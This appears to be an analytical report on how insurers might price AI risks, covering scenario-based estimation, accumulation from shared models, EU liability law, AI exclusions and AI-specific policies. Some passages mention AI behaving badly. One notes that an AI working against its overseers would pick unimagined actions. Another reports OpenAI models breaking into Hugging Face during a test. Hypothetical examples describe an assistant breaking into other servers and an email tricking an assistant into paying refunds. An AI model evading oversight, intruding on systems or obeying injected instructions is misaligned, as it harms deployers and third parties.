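The exercise is an imperfect precedent for AI. The Treasury asked about losses but not about the chance of such an attack, whereas underwriters in the proposed cycle would estimate both. Exposure to the attack is also easier to find, because radioactive dust settles on particular addresses. A flaw in a widely used AI model can affect any company whose suppliers use the model, and as the travel firm found, those suppliers may not know they use it. Insurers would need something like a map of which companies depend on which models before they could estimate losses from an AI scenario equally well.

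### How the estimate compares with history

Carpenter and colleagues prove three results about their method by comparing the cycle's estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history. She estimates the rate by dividing the number of past events by the years observed, and the cost by averaging past losses. With probability π, she also happens to think of an imagined risk.

The first result is that her estimate of expected loss is lower than the cycle's by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk. Suppose underwriters expect a large refund fraud once in ten years, at a cost of $500,000, which adds $50,000 a year to the estimate. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it herself, she will leave out $40,000 a year on average. The second result is that she also underestimates how much losses vary, which matters to anyone who has to hold reserves. The third is that the cycle's advantage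 is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if the analyst gets better at imagining risks on her own.

The mathematics is sound, but the first result measures the analyst's "bias" against the cycle's estimate, not the true expected loss. Every imagined risk adds to the total, so an analyst who leaves some out will get a lower figure. Suppose the underwriters expect the $500,000 fraud every year, but it happens once in 100 years. The true expected loss is $5,000 a year. An analyst who never thought of the fraud underestimates the loss by $5,000, while the underwriters overestimate it by $495,000.

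The paper allows for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures but assumes they are as likely to raise the average as to lower it. Such mistakes make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. If underwriters tended to exaggerate, the result would not hold in this form, so the method's value depends heavily on whether they do.

The paper also recommends that the agency keep writing scenarios as long as the expected gain, in accuracy and in ways to prevent harm, exceeds the cost of another round. This rule is reasonable but hard to apply, since the agency has to judge the value of a scenario nobody has thought of yet.

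### Why the writers should not set the odds

Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writers and underwriters to work separately so that underwriters can treat a frightening scenario with scepticism. A writer who has spent weeks working out how a disaster could happen will find it harder to call it nearly impossible than an underwriter who had no part in writing the scenario.

An exaggerated estimate could push the total risk past a "red line" and lead a regulator to delay or prohibit a useful technology because of one badly judged scenario. In the paper's model, sceptical underwriters prevent this by lowering their estimate of how often an event happens as the imagined disaster grows. The separation makes such scepticism possible, but the model assumes that the underwriters have it. When Carpenter and colleagues assume anxious underwriters instead, the cycle can trigger a false alarm, most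 easily in the early rounds, that the analyst with her history books would have avoided.

The malware pilot gives some support for keeping people apart, because members of each group ended up with similar reasons and similar numbers. It also suggests that one panel of underwriters may not be enough. If Group A and Group B had been rival panels, an agency that consulted only one would not have known that the other's answer was very different.

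### Stories that seem likelier than they are

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it makes the scenario less probable. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

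Carpenter and colleagues argue that richer scenarios help underwriters estimate losses more precisely, and the Atlanta example supports them. But the same detail makes it harder to estimate a useful probability. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, while an underwriter needs the chance of a radioactive bomb in any large city, and the loss for a typical one. An agency could reduce the problem by asking for the loss in the detailed scenario and the probability of the whole class of events in separate questions, perhaps to separate people.

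The paper also acknowledges that scenario writers may prefer dramatic events or ones similar to those they already know. It recommends varied teams and outside checks on how they choose their subjects. It argues that even biased scenarios are better than none, as long as they are new. Such scenarios do improve the list of hazards, but they improve the estimate of total risk only if the numbers attached to them are roughly right.

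### Experts who never learn the answer

An underwriter who gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance per year will probably retire without learning how good her estimate was, whereas a weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right. Carpenter and colleagues concede that estimates for imagined events can't be checked against reality. They hope that underwriters will improve with practice, but practice without feedback may make their estimates more consistent without making them more accurate.

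There is little evidence about who estimates such risks best. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of biological catastrophe by subject experts and by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting questions that were settled within a few years. The typical superforecaster's estimate was about as low as those of the least worried fifth of the experts. The paper tends to favour the superforecasters' estimates but describes the evidence on their track records as scant. An agency could therefore get a very different estimate depending on which group it drew its panel from.

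An insurer could at least test its underwriters on questions with known answers, as Lorenz and Fritz did with language models. An underwriter who poorly estimates the number of hacking attacks last year is unlikely to estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe well. Good estimates on the test wouldn't show that an underwriter can estimate that risk, because the skill may not carry over to events so far outside experience.

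### How much is still missing

The proposal does not measure how many events remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave these events out of the comparison because neither the underwriters nor the analyst can estimate them. They warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and assume that they have missed little.

If several teams wrote scenarios separately, the agency could use the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the share of scenarios that only one team thought of. A high share would be a useful warning that another team would probably add more. But a low share would show only that the teams think alike, because the method measures what these people are likely to imagine next, not what could happen.

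Searching for unimagined events may also affect which ones happen. Carpenter and colleagues note that an AI system working against its overseers would have reason to choose an action they had not imagined, and that criminals could learn from published scenarios. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, but that would conflict with the last step of their cycle, and outsiders could not check or improve the private ones.

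Their simple loss model also treats events as independent, although a newly discovered weakness can lead to many attacks in quick succession. They expect a more complicated model could allow for this. It would need an estimate of how strongly the events are connected, and there is no data for that either.

The three results are theorems, so anyone who accepts their assumptions must accept the results. In practice, American insurers have estimated losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, and researchers have asked small panels to estimate parts of known cyberattacks. Carpenter and colleagues do not report a trial of the full cycle for AI. They say the best way to find out whether the cycle is worthless is to run it.

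### Deciding with rough numbers

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. Suppose the travel firm's advisers estimate the yearly chance of a $500,000 refund fraud at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The expected loss is between $500 and $50,000 a year. A daily limit on refunds that prevents the fraud and costs $300 a year to run is worth having whichever adviser is right. An extra clerk who would prevent the same fraud for $10,000 a year is worth hiring only if the chance is above 2%, so the firm has to look into why its advisers disagree.

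An insurer covering the firm has less freedom because it has to turn a range of $500 to $50,000 into a single price, even if it asks for the refund limit as a condition of cover.

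## What does an insurer need to price a risk, and what is missing here?

An insurer collects a modest premium from many customers and pays the large losses of a few. Its underwriter, who sets the price and terms, doesn't need to understand every cause of loss if she has a good record of past claims, because the record includes losses from causes nobody thought to list. For general-purpose AI models, the record is short, and developers keep changing the models.

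### How an underwriter builds a premium

The underwriter needs an exposure base, a measurable unit that grows with the risk. Insurers commonly use payroll for injuries to workers and sales for liability to customers. She then estimates the claim frequency and the average claim size. Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, the expected cost of claims per policy.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel firms, each with a booking assistant that handles a million bookings a year. If 2% of the firms make a claim each year and the average claim is $200,000, the pure premium is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 per firm, or $4 per thousand bookings.

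The number of bookings is a reasonable base for pricing the risk of wrong dates, since twice as many bookings should produce about twice as many errors. It works poorly for attacks through the assistant's code tool, because that risk depends on what the tool can access. For example, connecting the tool to the internet raises the risk without changing the number of bookings.

The insurer has to charge more than $4,000. It adds a loading for costs such as staff and sales commissions, and another for profit and the chance that claims exceed the estimate. If the first loading is 30% of the premium and the second is 10%, the remaining 60% has to cover the $4,000, so the premium is about $6,700.

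The insurer also sets a policy limit, the most it will pay on one policy. It can pass on part of its risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For example, a reinsurer might pay the cost of the year's claims above $10 million, up to $50 million.

If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect 20 a year, and between 11 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. At $200,000 each, those claims would total $2.2 million to $5.8 million. An insurer with only ten such firms would usually have no claims, but a single average claim would cost five times its pure premiums for the year.

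### When the claim rate is a guess

Now suppose the underwriter knows only that the claim rate is between 0.5% and 8%. The pure premium could be anything from $1,000 to $16,000. Adding customers reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong rate. If she assumes 2% and the true rate is 8%, the insurer will collect $4 million in pure premiums and should expect $16 million in claims. If she assumes 8% to be safe, most firms will find the policy too expensive.

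An underwriter could learn the annual claim rate by selling policies. Among 1,000 firms, a rate of 0.5% would produce about five claims in a year and a rate of 8% about 80, so she would soon know which was closer. But a cautious insurer might start with 50 firms, where the lower rate would probably produce no claims or one and the higher rate about four, which makes them harder to tell apart. Liability claims can also take years to arrive, and by then the firms will probably be using a newer model.

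### The missing row

Without a claims record, the underwriter has to build her estimate from a list of hazards. These invented figures produce the same $4,000.

| Hazard | Yearly chance per firm | Average loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many wrong bookings at once | 1.2% | $50,000 | $600 |
| Refund fraud | 0.6% | $400,000 | $2,400 |
| Leaked customer data | 0.2% | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | 2.0% | $200,000 | $4,000 |

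Suppose the assistant can also break into other companies' servers, and nobody has listed this hazard. If it has a 0.1% chance of happening at each firm each year and costs $3 million, the missing row adds $3,000 to the expected loss per firm, and the pure premium should have been $7,000. The underwriter may not notice for some time, because with 1,000 firms there is a 37% chance that the first year brings no such claim.

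A policy limit reduces what this hazard costs the insurer, even though nobody has identified the hazard. If the insurer pays at most $1 million per policy, the amount in the missing row falls from $3,000 to $1,000, and the firm bears the other $2 million of any such loss.

### One update, a thousand claims

So far, one firm's loss has had no effect on the others. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms use the same model and the only hazard is a faulty update, which has a 2% chance each year of costing every firm $200,000. Each firm still has a 2% chance of a $200,000 loss, so the pure premium is still $4,000 and the insurer's expected cost is still $4 million a year. But the insurer now pays $200 million in one year out of 50, on average, and nothing in the others.

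Insurers use the term accumulation for many losses from one cause at the same time. It makes the policy more expensive, even though the pure premium hasn't changed, because the insurer needs access to about $200 million to survive the bad year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this costs $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm.

The insurer could limit cover to $50,000 per firm, which would reduce the loss in a bad year to $50 million but leave the firms to bear three quarters of their losses. It could instead insure firms spread evenly over four unrelated models. The worst likely year would again cost $50 million, but such years would be about four times as frequent. Reinsurance spreads the loss further, unless the reinsurer also covers other insurers whose customers use the same model.

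CyberCube's 2026 paper *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) lists a flawed model version used by many deployers among its examples of accumulation. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits from their concern. The paper also gives a case from June, when the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after it had been available for only three days. The model returned on July 1. All firms that had already built products on it would have lost access on the same day.

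*Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024), written for a privacy consultancy that advises on such risks, sorts harms by the number, size and correlation of the claims. A chatbot that gives one user a wrong answer is an ordinary risk for an insurer, like a single-car crash. At the other extreme, an attacker could alter a model at its developer and cause every product built on it to fail. Selby thinks this could lead to up to hundreds of millions of claims and may be uninsurable.

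Insurers will find it hard to map which customers depend on which model. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. They expect even honest answers to an insurer's questionnaire to be wrong or incomplete, because companies' use of AI is changing so quickly.

### Which conditions of insurability are under strain?

Insurers have long had rules of thumb for which risks they can cover. Unanticipated capabilities strain some of these conditions much more than others.

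| Condition | Why an insurer needs it | Strain from unanticipated capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable loss | To settle claims and estimate their average size | Moderate. A false refund has a definite amount, but nobody can estimate the cost of a harm nobody has described. |
| Independence | So that customers without losses can pay for those with losses | Severe. Firms that use the same model share its undiscovered capabilities. |
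| Bounded maximum loss | So that one event can't bankrupt the insurer | Severe, although policy limits can cap the insurer's share. |
| Past data | To estimate frequency and size | Severe. A new model or tool can make old claims a poor guide. |
| Control of moral hazard | So that insured customers stay careful | Moderate. The insurer can require general safeguards, but not one against a specific trick nobody knows. |
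| Control of adverse selection | So that the riskiest customers are not the main buyers | Mild. A firm can't buy cover because of a capability it doesn't know about. |

Moral hazard would arise if the travel firm bought insurance against refund fraud and then stopped having a clerk approve large refunds. The insurer can respond by making the clerk's approval a condition of cover.

Adverse selection is harder to see from outside. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms have a claim rate of 0.5% and the other half 3.5%. The average is 2%, so the insurer bases its price on an expected loss of $4,000 per firm. The careful firms have expected losses of only $1,000 each, so they don't buy cover. The insurer is left with the others, whose expected losses are $7,000 each.

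The "mild" rating in the table applies only when a firm and its insurer are equally ignorant. The developer may know more than either, but it isn't a party to their contract. Once a firm has seen its assistant do something alarming, it has a reason to buy cover before the insurer finds out.

### The Geneva Association's study

The most detailed published assessment is *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, which has an interest in showing that there is a market. It reports a February 2025 online survey of 600 people who make or influence their companies' insurance decisions, with 100 each from China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Respondents answered 22 questions. They had to understand roughly what generative AI is, use it at work and have bought or renewed business insurance in the past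 three years.

More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Cybersecurity was the risk they most often wanted to insure against, chosen by more than half, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. About 35% had already received inaccurate or misleading output. Companies that used the technology heavily or had suffered severe failures were more interested in insurance, as one would expect with adverse selection.

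These figures show interest, not sales. The survey left out companies that don't use generative AI, and saying yes didn't commit anyone to buying. "At least 10% more" may also be far too little to cover the risk. If a travel firm pays $10,000 for its present insurance, another 10% is $1,000, a quarter of the pure premium in the example. In the same report, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine describes current demand as limited.

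More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies surveyed believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI risks. Some may be right, but companies can easily misjudge what their policies cover. *AI Insurability*, an article by Eling, Jia and Wang about the same survey, reports that many decision-makers felt ill-equipped to judge their exposure or their need for insurance.

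Jia and colleagues assessed the supply side by rating generative AI against nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The criteria include most of the conditions in the table, along with affordable premiums, acceptable limits, consistency with public policy and legality. Generative AI rated worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and the difference between what customers and insurers know. The researchers call the ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

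They were more optimistic about data and expected enough claims to make estimates in the medium term. This is plausible for common problems such as inaccurate answers, which most versions of a model will share to some extent, but less so for a capability that first appears in next year's model. Asaka comes closer to this problem when he writes that the range of queries a general-purpose language model can answer makes it extremely difficult to anticipate every incident, even when a company uses the model for a specialised purpose. He also finds it hard to know when to underwrite a model that keeps changing.

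Jia and colleagues consider older, narrow AI systems much easier to insure because they do defined tasks within known limits. Some insurers have found a way to treat a generative model as if it were a narrow system.

### Why a performance guarantee can be priced

The reinsurer Munich Re says it insured its first AI risk in 2018 and its first large language model in 2019. It offers guarantees of a model's performance. For example, the seller of a fraud-detection model can promise its customers that the model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re compensates them for losses if it doesn't. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, an undated paper that promotes this business, explains what such a guarantee requires for a generative model:

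- The evaluation covers a single specified task.
- The company that builds the application defines the permitted inputs, for instance by restricting the topics of questions.
- Both sides agree on exactly what counts as a failure, such as a false statement.
- The test data represent the whole range of permitted inputs.
- Both sides agree on a threshold for poor performance.

With these, the insurer can calculate a price. Suppose a model sorts refund requests into valid and invalid ones, and makes 80 mistakes in 10,000 tests. The insurer promises to pay $100,000 if the model makes more than 100 mistakes in the next 10,000 requests. If those requests resemble the tests, the chance of a payout is about 7%, allowing for luck in both the tests and the later requests. The pure premium is then about $7,000. If the insurer pays only for more than 120 mistakes, the chance falls to about 0.2% and the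 pure premium to about $200.

The insurer can price the guarantee largely because it doesn't cover unanticipated capabilities. The insurer pays when the model sorts refund requests badly, so it doesn't have to know what else the model can do. If the model turns out to be able to break into servers, the guarantee is unaffected, but the firm has no cover for the damage. Munich Re considers it nearly impossible to determine one constant performance threshold for a model that people use indiscriminately for many purposes.

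The guarantee's terms also allow for model updates. Munich Re can pause the guarantee, adjust the threshold or change the fee if the underlying general-purpose model gets significantly worse, or if Munich Re expects it to. This protects Munich Re from some of the accumulation in the earlier example, but a firm could lose its cover just when a faulty update makes that cover most useful.

### Negligence and foreseeable harm

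A performance guarantee pays when a measured number crosses a set threshold, whereas a liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes to other people. The underwriter of a liability policy therefore has to predict what courts will decide as well as what the assistant will do.

In a negligence claim, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In common-law countries such as England and Canada, the kind of harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not. According to Selby, Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer false advice about bereavement fares. An airline can easily foresee that a customer will rely on wrong information about fares.

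An insurer's costs can rise because knowledge of a hazard has spread, even if the hazard is no more common than before. Suppose the travel firm's assistant writes a program that moves strangers to later flights. If nobody in the firm's position could reasonably have expected anything like this, a stranger's negligence claim may fail. She then bears the loss, and the firm's insurer pays at most for the firm's lawyers. After a similar incident has been in the news, the next firm will find it much harder to call the harm unforeseeable, and its insurer may have to pay the claim.

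The deployer may also have to pay for the developer's mistakes. Jia and colleagues observe that suppliers of generative AI usually include waivers in their contracts that leave liability with the business that deals directly with the customer. A waiver can also stop the deployer's insurer from recovering its payout from the developer. Some deployers in turn pass losses on to their clients. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses from its AI agent.

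### The new European rules

A European Union law will soon make some of these claims much easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

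The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects that safety. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Directive, add that a manufacturer whose product can start to behave in unexpected ways should still be liable for any harm this causes. A developer therefore can't avoid liability simply by showing that it did not expect what its model did.

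Victims also face a lighter burden of proof. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can still challenge her evidence.

A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product, so the travel firm could be liable for an assistant that carries its brand. The developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The victim can then claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays may try to recover a share from the other under national law. A contract can't limit what they owe the victim. If the firm builds its assistant on a free, open model supplied non-commercially, the model's supplier is exempt and the firm bears the full amount itself.

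A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer as well. Where safety law sets no other test, a change counts as substantial only if, among other conditions, the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. The developer's list of uses and hazards could therefore affect whether the developer or the deployer pays.

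Even so, most of the travel firm's hazards fall outside the directive, which covers only death and injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. A guest who falls ill after following a chatbot's recipe might have a claim, although courts may have to decide whether bad advice is a defect in the software or only information, which is not a product. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a stranger who loses money because the assistant moved her flight has no claim under it, and neither does the firm if it loses $500,000 to refund fraud.

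For financial losses, people still depend on contracts and national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Insurers therefore have to set prices without knowing whether the EU will adopt such a law.

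### A defect nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers are still not liable for a defect if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. This defence could matter a great deal for unanticipated capabilities. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to the debate that followed thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss, and neither the manufacturer nor its insurer pays compensation.

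The legal test is objective and depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer can't use the defence just because it ran few tests itself. If another laboratory had already published a prompt that brings out the capability, the defence should fail.

The defence also depends on what was known when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer controlled it, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Two years after GPT-3's release, researchers found that step-by-step prompting improved its reasoning. A developer in that position could argue that nobody knew of the technique at launch, but a victim could reply that the developer still controlled the model when the technique became known.

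Much will also depend on how courts define the defect. If the defect is the ability to write a particular kind of harmful program, the developer may be able to prove that nobody could have discovered it. But the defence looks weak if the defect is the lack of safeguards against unexpected behaviour in general, because researchers have warned of such behaviour for years. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the second reading, but courts have not yet decided.

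Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 draft of the directive, argues that lawmakers should abolish the defence for AI or courts should read it very narrowly, because otherwise people harmed by unpredictable products would have no claim. He reports that most respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to keep the defence. Without it, developers and their insurers would owe compensation for harms that nobody could have known about, and insurers would have to price those harms somehow.

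The final directive keeps the defence but lets member states maintain existing exceptions and create new ones for specific categories of products. An insurer could therefore need to charge a higher liability premium for the same model in one country than in another. Victims generally have ten years to bring a claim, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear, so an insurer may not learn for many years whether its price was right.

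### Is early cyber insurance a good precedent?

Insurers have sold cover for a new technology before, despite having little data. According to Selby, the first cyber insurance policies appeared in 1997. Jia and colleagues describe these policies as narrow, with very low limits. They recommend that insurers also start with small trial products for AI instead of waiting for perfect data.

The comparison with cyber insurance supports starting with low coverage limits. Cyber risk also changes, because attackers respond to every new defence, but the market still grew. Low limits kept early mistakes affordable, and insurers learned which safeguards to require.

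The history of cyber insurance is less reassuring about accumulation, where one event causes losses for many policyholders at once. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world after attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Selby puts the losses at $10 billion, of which insurance covered $3 billion. Insurers then tightened their exclusions, and after a wave of ransomware they raised prices, lowered limits and required better security. Some insurers left the market, and some customers decided the cover was no longer worth buying. In 2021, insurers still passed more than 45% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, far more than for other kinds of insurance.

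AI risk is also harder for insurers to learn about than cyber risk. Asaka notes that cyber insurance mainly covers outside attacks and has fairly well-established measures of a company's security. A generative model can also cause a loss through its own errors, and Laux and colleagues add that this can happen even when the model is working as designed.

Twenty years passed between the first cyber policies and NotPetya. In the example of the faulty update, an insurer has a 67% chance of going 20 years without seeing the event, and could easily take its profits over that time as proof that its price was right.

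## How have insurers and developers dealt with risks that cannot be priced?

Insurers that can't price AI losses still have to decide how their policies will treat them. Since 2025, many American insurers have prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Others have kept their old wording, and a few sell cover designed for AI. Developers keep much of their risk and pass some of it to customers by contract.

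### Writing AI out of the policy

Many American businesses carry a general liability policy, which pays when the business injures people, damages their property or harms them through what it publishes, for instance by defamation. Insurers base most of these policies on standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office. In July 2025 the office published three optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI. The trade magazine Insurance Journal describes them based on Verisk's summary.

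| Form | What the insurer no longer pays for if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Under the broadest form, the travel firm would no longer be covered if the assistant wrongly told a customer with a nut allergy that a hotel's kitchen was safe. The form would not affect cover for refund fraud, because a general liability policy doesn't cover money stolen from the firm itself.

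An exclusion like this protects the insurer from losses caused by unanticipated capabilities, because the insurer only has to show that the loss arose out of generative AI.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with a clause for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. The clause excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

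### How widely do insurers use the exclusions?

Insurers must file new wording with state regulators, so outsiders can count the filings. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Every state except Minnesota had at least one, Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

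A filing shows that an insurer may use a clause in a state, but not how many customers have it in their policies. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. The title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore overstates the evidence, because the article's figure of 2,369 is a count of filings. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

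State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

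### What does "arising out of" mean?

Suppose a clerk at the travel firm uses a chatbot to draft walking directions to a hotel, and a guest who follows them falls on an unlit path. If "arising out of" is read narrowly, the insurer can refuse to pay only if an error by the chatbot caused the fall. If it is read broadly, the insurer can refuse because the chatbot helped write the directions. Trades Coverage similarly warns contractors that the exclusion could apply if a builder uses AI for a single estimate that contributes to a later claim, even though people did the rest of the job.

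American courts have often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, said in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the AI clauses.

The definition of generative AI may also cause disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of faulty products. The system writes nothing, but an insurer might argue that "pass" is a response and that the system is therefore generative AI.

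CSIS points out that, because Berkley's wording includes "alleged", a defendant could lose its cover just because the victim's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

### The insurers' case and their customers' case

Lam argues that an insurer must charge a premium that matches the risk it accepts, and that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to cover some risks at all. General liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, according to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, so customers who hardly use AI would help pay for the losses of heavy users. The losses may also grow quickly. US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI cover. Lyons's vision system shows how one mistake can lead to thousands of identical claims, an accumulation that can bankrupt an insurer.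 Insurers that exclude AI from ordinary policies can price and sell AI cover separately, as they did with cyber risk.

Business customers and their brokers reply that they can't separate AI from the rest of their work. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). These policies have always covered losses such as a guest's fall, which costs the same whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote the directions. Contractors can't easily buy the cover back. Trades Coverage found no state-regulated standalone product that replaces it, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when insurers excluded cyber risk. A small firm may also lose work, because many businesses only hire suppliers who can prove they are insured.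 *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on an OECD website, recommends that insurers charge lower premiums to customers with good safeguards instead of excluding AI.

The insurers' argument is most convincing when a widely used model has a fault, while their customers' argument is most convincing when AI played a small part in a single injury. An insurer could exclude losses from the model fault and still cover the injury. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, expect some insurers to try this, with exclusions or lower limits that apply only to failures at a model provider.

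### Policies that don't mention AI

An older policy may cover AI losses because its wording neither includes nor excludes them, which insurers call silent AI cover. The customer may believe it is covered when the insurer disagrees, and they find out only when somebody makes a claim.

Coverage depends largely on how a policy describes the event. If a stranger's email tricks a travel firm's AI assistant into paying refunds, the firm might claim on its cyber policy, which covers "unauthorized access" to its computers. The insurer could reply that nobody broke in, since the assistant had permission to read the email and make the payments. The firm might then claim on its crime policy, but the insurer could dispute whether the firm was deceived directly.

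After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, a review with input from about 700 heads of corporate security advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does without instructions.

Nobody knows how much silent cover exists. A July report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) put the silent share of insurers' exposure to AI agents at more than 90%, but AIUC sells AI cover and benefits if customers distrust their old policies. By contrast, CSIS cites a Geneva Association table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes the gap in cover look larger than it is, because the table would mark 98 combinations as excluded even if each risk were fully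 covered by exactly one kind of policy.

From 2019, the London insurance market Lloyd's required its members to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, which some policies had left unstated. A similar rule for AI would probably lead to more exclusions, but customers would at least know about them before a loss.

### Who sells AI cover?

Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes AI losses. These are some of the products that CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe.

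| Seller | Losses covered | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | False output, poor performance, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including false output and leaked data | Up to $50 million per customer, who must be certified against a standard called AIUC-1 |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Applies to one defined use of a model |
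| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people | An addition to a cyber policy |

A limit of $25 million would be ample for the travel firm, since the refund fraud in the earlier examples costs $500,000, but the firm has difficulty finding a suitable policy. AXA XL's addition excludes firms that use another company's model through a service such as ChatGPT. Newer products are aimed at smaller customers. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance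 for US SMEs* (2026).

AIUC's certification is the clearest example of an audit as a condition of cover. Outside evaluators test the customer's agent against the standard every quarter, which shortens the time a new model version can go unexamined. The broad wording of such policies may help more than the audits with hazards that nobody has listed. If the policy covers any "AI agent failure", the firm can claim for an unlisted one, although it may have to argue about what counts as an agent failure.

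### Mapping threats to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to show systematically which AI losses insurers say they cover. They compared each of 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists use, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately classified every combination, using product pages, regulatory filings and news reports.

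| Classification | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | |
| Total | 1,430 | |

The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, so they call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound. The result also depends on which items they included, and more than half were AI products. Each combination counts equally, whether the insurer has ten customers or 10,000. For these reasons, the result does not mean that insurers cover half of all AI risk.

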